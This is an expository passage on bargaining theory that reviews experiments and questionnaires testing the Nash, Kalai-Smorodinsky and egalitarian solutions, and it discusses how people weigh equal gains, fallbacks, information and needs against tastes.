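Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, seated 60 male students in 30 pairs, with the members of each pair facing each other across a table. Each pair could divide some money if they agreed on how to split it. Otherwise, each player got only a dollar for taking part. Each player knew what every division was worth to the other.

Ten pairs divided a dollar without any restriction, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under the restriction that one player could get at most 60 cents. This is almost the enlarged problem of Example B, where the cap is half of the total instead of 60%. If both players value money linearly, the rules give these divisions:

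| Rule | Capped player | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| Egalitarian | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 37.5¢ | 62.5¢ |
| Equal-loss | 30¢ | 70¢ |
| Relative utilitarian | 60¢ | 40¢ |

All ten pairs again split the dollar equally. Nydegger and Owen concluded that this result supports Nash's independence axiom over Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom. It does support independence, but it doesn't count against monotonicity. Lifting the cap raises only the capped player's ideal payoff, so individual monotonicity requires only that this player not get less without the cap, and the player got 50 cents either way. The result does count against the Kalai-Smorodinsky *solution*, which follows from monotonicity only when combined with scale invariance and the other axioms.

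The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth two cents each to one player and one cent each to the other. Any rule that is symmetric, Pareto optimal and scale invariant gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, so that each got 40 cents. Scale invariance is therefore the axiom they violated. The egalitarian solution, applied to money, fits the results from all 30 pairs.

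The experiment's published results show that people prefer equal gains to equal sacrifices, although Nalebuff cites it as evidence of the opposite. Equal sacrifices would have given the players 80 cents and 20 cents, each 40 cents less than the most that player could have had.

The chips do not test scale invariance alone, because the second cent per chip is a real gain, as in Volij and Winter's similar example. The setting may also partly explain why the results were perfectly uniform. Nydegger and Owen suggest that strangers in an unfamiliar situation fall back on a shared norm of fairness. It must also be harder to demand 62.5 cents from someone across the table than from someone out of sight.

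### What changes when players know each other's prizes

In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) had players divide lottery tickets instead of cash so they could test the rules without assuming that people value money linearly. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. If we set a player's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility to 0 for winning nothing and 1 for winning the prize, the player's utility from a share of the tickets is by definition the chance of winning. The experimenters therefore knew the feasible set in utilities, whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

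The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and each played four games against different opponents. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, while in 8 pairs each knew only their own. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) summarises the results as player 1's percentage of the tickets minus player 2's.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Cap on player 2's tickets | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Average, prizes known | Average, prizes hidden |
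|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players didn't know each other's prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally in every game, as the Nash solution predicts. When they did know, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets, which brought their expected winnings closer together. The cap by itself made almost no difference, which is further evidence against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

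The feasible set in utilities was the same whether the prizes were known or hidden. No rule that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point can match both columns of averages, so the experiment casts doubt on Nash's use of those two things to describe a negotiation, as well as on particular axioms. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) ran a follow-up experiment to separate the effects of what each bargainer knows.

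The near-equal division of tickets with hidden prizes has two possible explanations. The players may have behaved as scale invariance requires, or they may have equalised the only thing they could both see. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment distinguishes between these explanations by having 46 pairs divide chips with a cash value. In one game, player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75, and each chip given to player 2 left player 1 with two fewer. Any symmetric, Pareto optimal and scale-invariant rule gives them 75 and 37.5 chips, a difference of 37.5. Players who knew only the value of their own chips instead came close to equalising the number of chips, which they could both see. The average difference was about 7 chips among pairs whose chips had the same value and 4 among pairs whose chips did not.

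When both players knew that a chip was worth one cent to player 1 and three cents to player 2, the agreements moved about three quarters of the way from equal chips to equal money. Of the 41 Pareto optimal agreements in these games, 37 lay between those two divisions. The players seem to have been influenced by both standards, and each had a reason to appeal to the one that favoured them.

Roth and Malouf also report two games that distinguish between versions of equal gains. In one, player 1 could have up to a 60% chance of winning and player 2 up to a 30% chance, and both could have their maximum at once. The egalitarian solution looked wasteful for this rectangle earlier because equal gains would limit player 1 to 30%. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60% and 30%, and only one chose 30% each.

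In the other game, the players' chances could add up to at most 90%, and player 2's could not exceed 40%. The egalitarian solution gives 40% to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 about 62% and player 2 about 28%. The Nash solution gives 50% and 40%, as does the modified egalitarian rule, which equalises gains and then hands out what is left. Of the 19 pairs, 10 chose 50% and 40%, one chose 40% each, four reached other agreements, none of them the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, and four failed to agree.

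These players were willing to share equally, but not to give up gains for the sake of equality. This is evidence against strong monotonicity, since any symmetric rule that satisfies it has to waste something in the rectangle, but not against individual monotonicity, which the modified rule satisfies.

### How much people will pay for equality

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms one by one, with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs they sold to the experimenters for real money. They could chat, make offers and withdraw them, or quit. The experimenters varied how many eggs each player's hens laid, how many hens each player would have without an agreement, and whether a player paid a 66% tax on earnings above some limit. This gave 12 versions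 of the problem, and in all of them the players could see each other's circumstances.

About 86% of the pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements distributed all the hens. In the one fully symmetric version, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that player 50 hens and the other 100, so that both earned the same. The results were therefore largely consistent with Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality and symmetry, but again violated scale invariance.

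Navarro and Veszteg also report support for both independence and individual monotonicity. Consistent with independence, a tax generally made no difference if it left the usual agreement available. They tested monotonicity with two versions in which the tax made the usual equal division impossible. The taxed player earned about 11 units less in these versions and the opponent about 10 more, although a direct comparison in Paris showed no significant difference for one of them.

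People did not violate monotonicity in these cases, but the Nash solution would not have violated it either, so the test is less informative than it sounds. The axiom requires only that the taxed player not gain from the tax. Navarro and Veszteg set each tax limit at the player's earnings under the Nash solution, so under that solution the tax would have changed nothing, which the axiom allows.

Kalai's theorem about proportional solutions links these two axioms to comparing the players' gains. These players clearly made comparisons, but many compared total earnings instead of gains over the disagreement payoff. In five versions, equal earnings would have left one player worse off than having no agreement. Some players accepted such an agreement, although Nash and his successors had assumed that nobody would and thought this too obvious to need a defence.

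| Part of the disagreement payoff that one player gives up for equal earnings | Share of agreements with equal earnings |
|---|---|
| 17% | 32% |
| 44% | About 19% |
| 62% | None |

In one version, one player would have had 180 units of money without an agreement and the other would have had 30. More than half of the agreements left someone with less than they could have had by quitting. In most of those, the player with the worse fallback had first proposed equal earnings and then refused to take less. Equality cost the other player 80 units (80 euro cents in Paris, 80 yen in Tokyo), so we can't conclude that people would do the same with a salary or a house. But the table suggests that even for small sums people weigh equality against its cost.

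Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with six rules. *Equal division* gives both players the same final payoff and ignores what they would get without an agreement (their disagreement payoffs). *Deal-me-out* does the same unless equal payoffs would leave a player below their disagreement payoff, in which case that player gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. Another of the six, which divides in proportion to the disagreement payoffs, did poorly on both measures.

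| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Share of agreements it matches exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 45.5% |

The shares overlap because the rules often select the same agreement. Equal division ranks first by one measure and near the bottom by the other because it is exactly right for many pairs and far off for the rest. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are equally far from the data on average, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Navarro and Veszteg found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 84 new participants, who divided tokens instead of hens.

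None of the experiments described so far reproduces Example A. What people would do there is unclear, because choosing equality over the Nash agreement would reduce their total by nearly a tenth. Duffy and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Galeotti and co-authors in which pairs chose from two or three fixed allocations. When an equal allocation competed with an unequal one that had a larger total, a substantial proportion of pairs chose the larger total, even though the equal allocation wasted nothing. Some people might therefore accept the outcome that Kalai and Smorodinsky found objectionable.

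### Nash against Kalai in a market

Duffy and colleagues tested a different kind of monotonicity. Their experiment reproduces the monetary models described earlier, in which, under the Nash solution, a buyer can gain from bringing less money. The 150 participants were students, half buyers and half sellers, in 15 sessions of ten. In each of 30 rounds, randomly matched pairs had two minutes to agree on a quantity of a good and a payment in tokens. Buyers had 30, 60 or 315 tokens, depending on the session. With 315, they could easily pay for the quantity that produced the largest total gain, but 30 or 60 was not enough to buy it.

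Later authors have described the result differently because two bargaining rules are named after Kalai. Steinerberger, for example, cites it as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But Duffy and colleagues compared the Nash solution with Kalai's *proportional* rule of 1977, which becomes the egalitarian solution when both players have equal weight. They left out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because it responds to the buyer's money much as the Nash solution does. The table also includes the Kalai-Smorodinsky predictions, calculated from their payoff formulas.

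| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's gain: Nash | Buyer's gain: Kalai-Smorodinsky | Buyer's gain: egalitarian | Buyer's average gain in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.4 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

With 30 tokens, the Kalai-Smorodinsky prediction is about twice what buyers got, and slightly further off than the Nash prediction. The experiment therefore counts against both scale-invariant rules. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Duffy and colleagues also conclude in favour of the proportional rule.

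No fixed weights for bargaining power make the Nash solution fit all the sessions. Buyers with plenty of tokens got half of the total gain, which suggests equal weights. To fit the other sessions, the buyer's weight would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.31 with 60 tokens and to 0.15 with 30. The theory doesn't explain why a buyer with fewer tokens should have so much less power.

Here too, equality reduced the players' combined points. With 30 tokens, an average trade gave the two players a combined 53 points, while the Nash agreement would have given them more than 70. The seller would have had fewer points under that agreement, and the players had no other way to share the extra gain.

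Even a very regular pattern of equal splits doesn't establish that the players were motivated by fairness. Buyers who made the opening offer asked for a share about 9 percentage points larger than the one they eventually got, and sellers also began by favouring themselves. Duffy and colleagues infer that equality came from the back-and-forth of bargaining, not from an inherent desire for fairness. Fairness may still have played a role, because a player who expects to end at an equal split has a reason to ask for more at first.

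Duffy and colleagues also mention an exception among the studies discussed here, a 1978 experiment by Heckathorn in which participants were more likely to reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### How much fallbacks and patience count

Laboratory experiments give some support to those who think shares should follow bargaining power, but less than theory predicts. When two people divide a fixed sum that both value linearly, all three unweighted rules give a player 50 cents more for each extra dollar in that player's disagreement payoff. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, varied these payoffs from round to round and told both players what they were. The players responded only about half as much as predicted, gaining roughly 25 cents for each extra dollar.

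The weak response appeared both in free negotiation and in Nash's demand game, and it persisted with experience and with moderately larger stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich prove that risk aversion can't explain it, and show that a simple model in which players also care about each other's payoffs can.

Navarro and Veszteg found an even weaker response. In most versions of their problem, an extra hen in a player's fallback added only about a tenth of a hen to that player's share, whereas the Nash solution would add half a hen. The effect rose to nearly 0.3 of a hen in the versions where equal earnings would have left one player worse off than no agreement. Deal-me-out would produce a pattern like this, because under that rule a fallback has no effect until it exceeds the equal share.

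Deal-me-out also gives the division that the outside option principle predicts when two equally patient players divide a fixed sum. That principle is based on strategic reasoning, and it did well in the experiment by Binmore and colleagues. But Navarro and Veszteg's results give reason to doubt that strategy fully explains how people bargain. Many players whose fallback was better than the equal share accepted an equal split, though they could have earned more by leaving.

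A broader test, Kahn and Murnighan's (1993) *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end, and who moved first. This time the data largely refuted the strategic theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference.

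A similar mixture appears when players differ in patience. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studies players who discount delay at different rates, and reports that learning, rationality and fairness all helped to determine the outcome. A model in which players gradually move towards the most profitable choices fitted the data only when it also included a tendency to refuse unfair offers.

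Differences between individuals seem to matter little in these experiments. Navarro and Veszteg estimated how many hens each participant tended to gain or lose across the rounds, after allowing for the circumstances of each problem. Gains or losses of more than 10 hens out of 150 were extremely rare, so the researchers found no support for the widespread use of unequal weights. But experimenters assign fallbacks at random and pair students with similar students, so any two of these participants differed far less than a landlord and a tenant who urgently needs a home.

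People's weak response to power in these experiments undermines one practical argument for rewarding it, that the stronger side will reject anything less. It does not show that power ought to count for little. The weaker side was often the one that refused. In 64% of the disagreements in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, the player with the worse fallback had refused to earn less than the other, even though the offer would have left both better off than no deal. An arbitrator who wants a settlement to hold has to consider such refusals too.

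### What people call fair

Questionnaires ask people to judge a division in which they have no stake, which removes the pressure of bargaining. In the best-known example, *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide a shipment of 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

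Smith should clearly have all the avocados, so the question is how to divide the grapefruits. If disagreement would leave both with nothing, the Nash solution gives all 12 to Jones. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give Jones 8 and Smith 4, so that each gets 800 milligrams. About four fifths of the respondents chose this division.

The two rules that agree here give different answers in another version of the question, where Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. This change can't affect the division under a scale-invariant rule, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gives Jones 8 grapefruits and the Nash solution still gives him 12. Equal gains gives Jones only 4, because Smith now needs more fruit to get as much of the vitamin as Jones. Most respondents again chose equal gains. They had nothing to win, and their judgements about needs violate scale invariance,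 as do the results of the bargaining experiments.

Respondents answered differently when the question was about tastes instead of health. Yaari and Bar-Hillel told another group that Jones and Smith wanted the fruit because they liked it, and replaced the milligrams with the prices each would pay. The proportions were the same as in the original question, but support for equalising the benefits fell from about four fifths to less than a third. Respondents evidently thought that someone who needs more fruit to stay healthy has a stronger claim to extra fruit than someone who is hard to please, a view similar to Dworkin's on expensive tastes.

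No rule based only on utilities can match these respondents' answers, because the two questions have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point. Most people seem to distinguish needs from tastes without training in philosophy, and there are respectable arguments for doing so, though these answers don't prove that the two deserve different treatment. An arbitrator who accepts the distinction has to ask what the parties want the goods for before deciding whether to equalise their gains.
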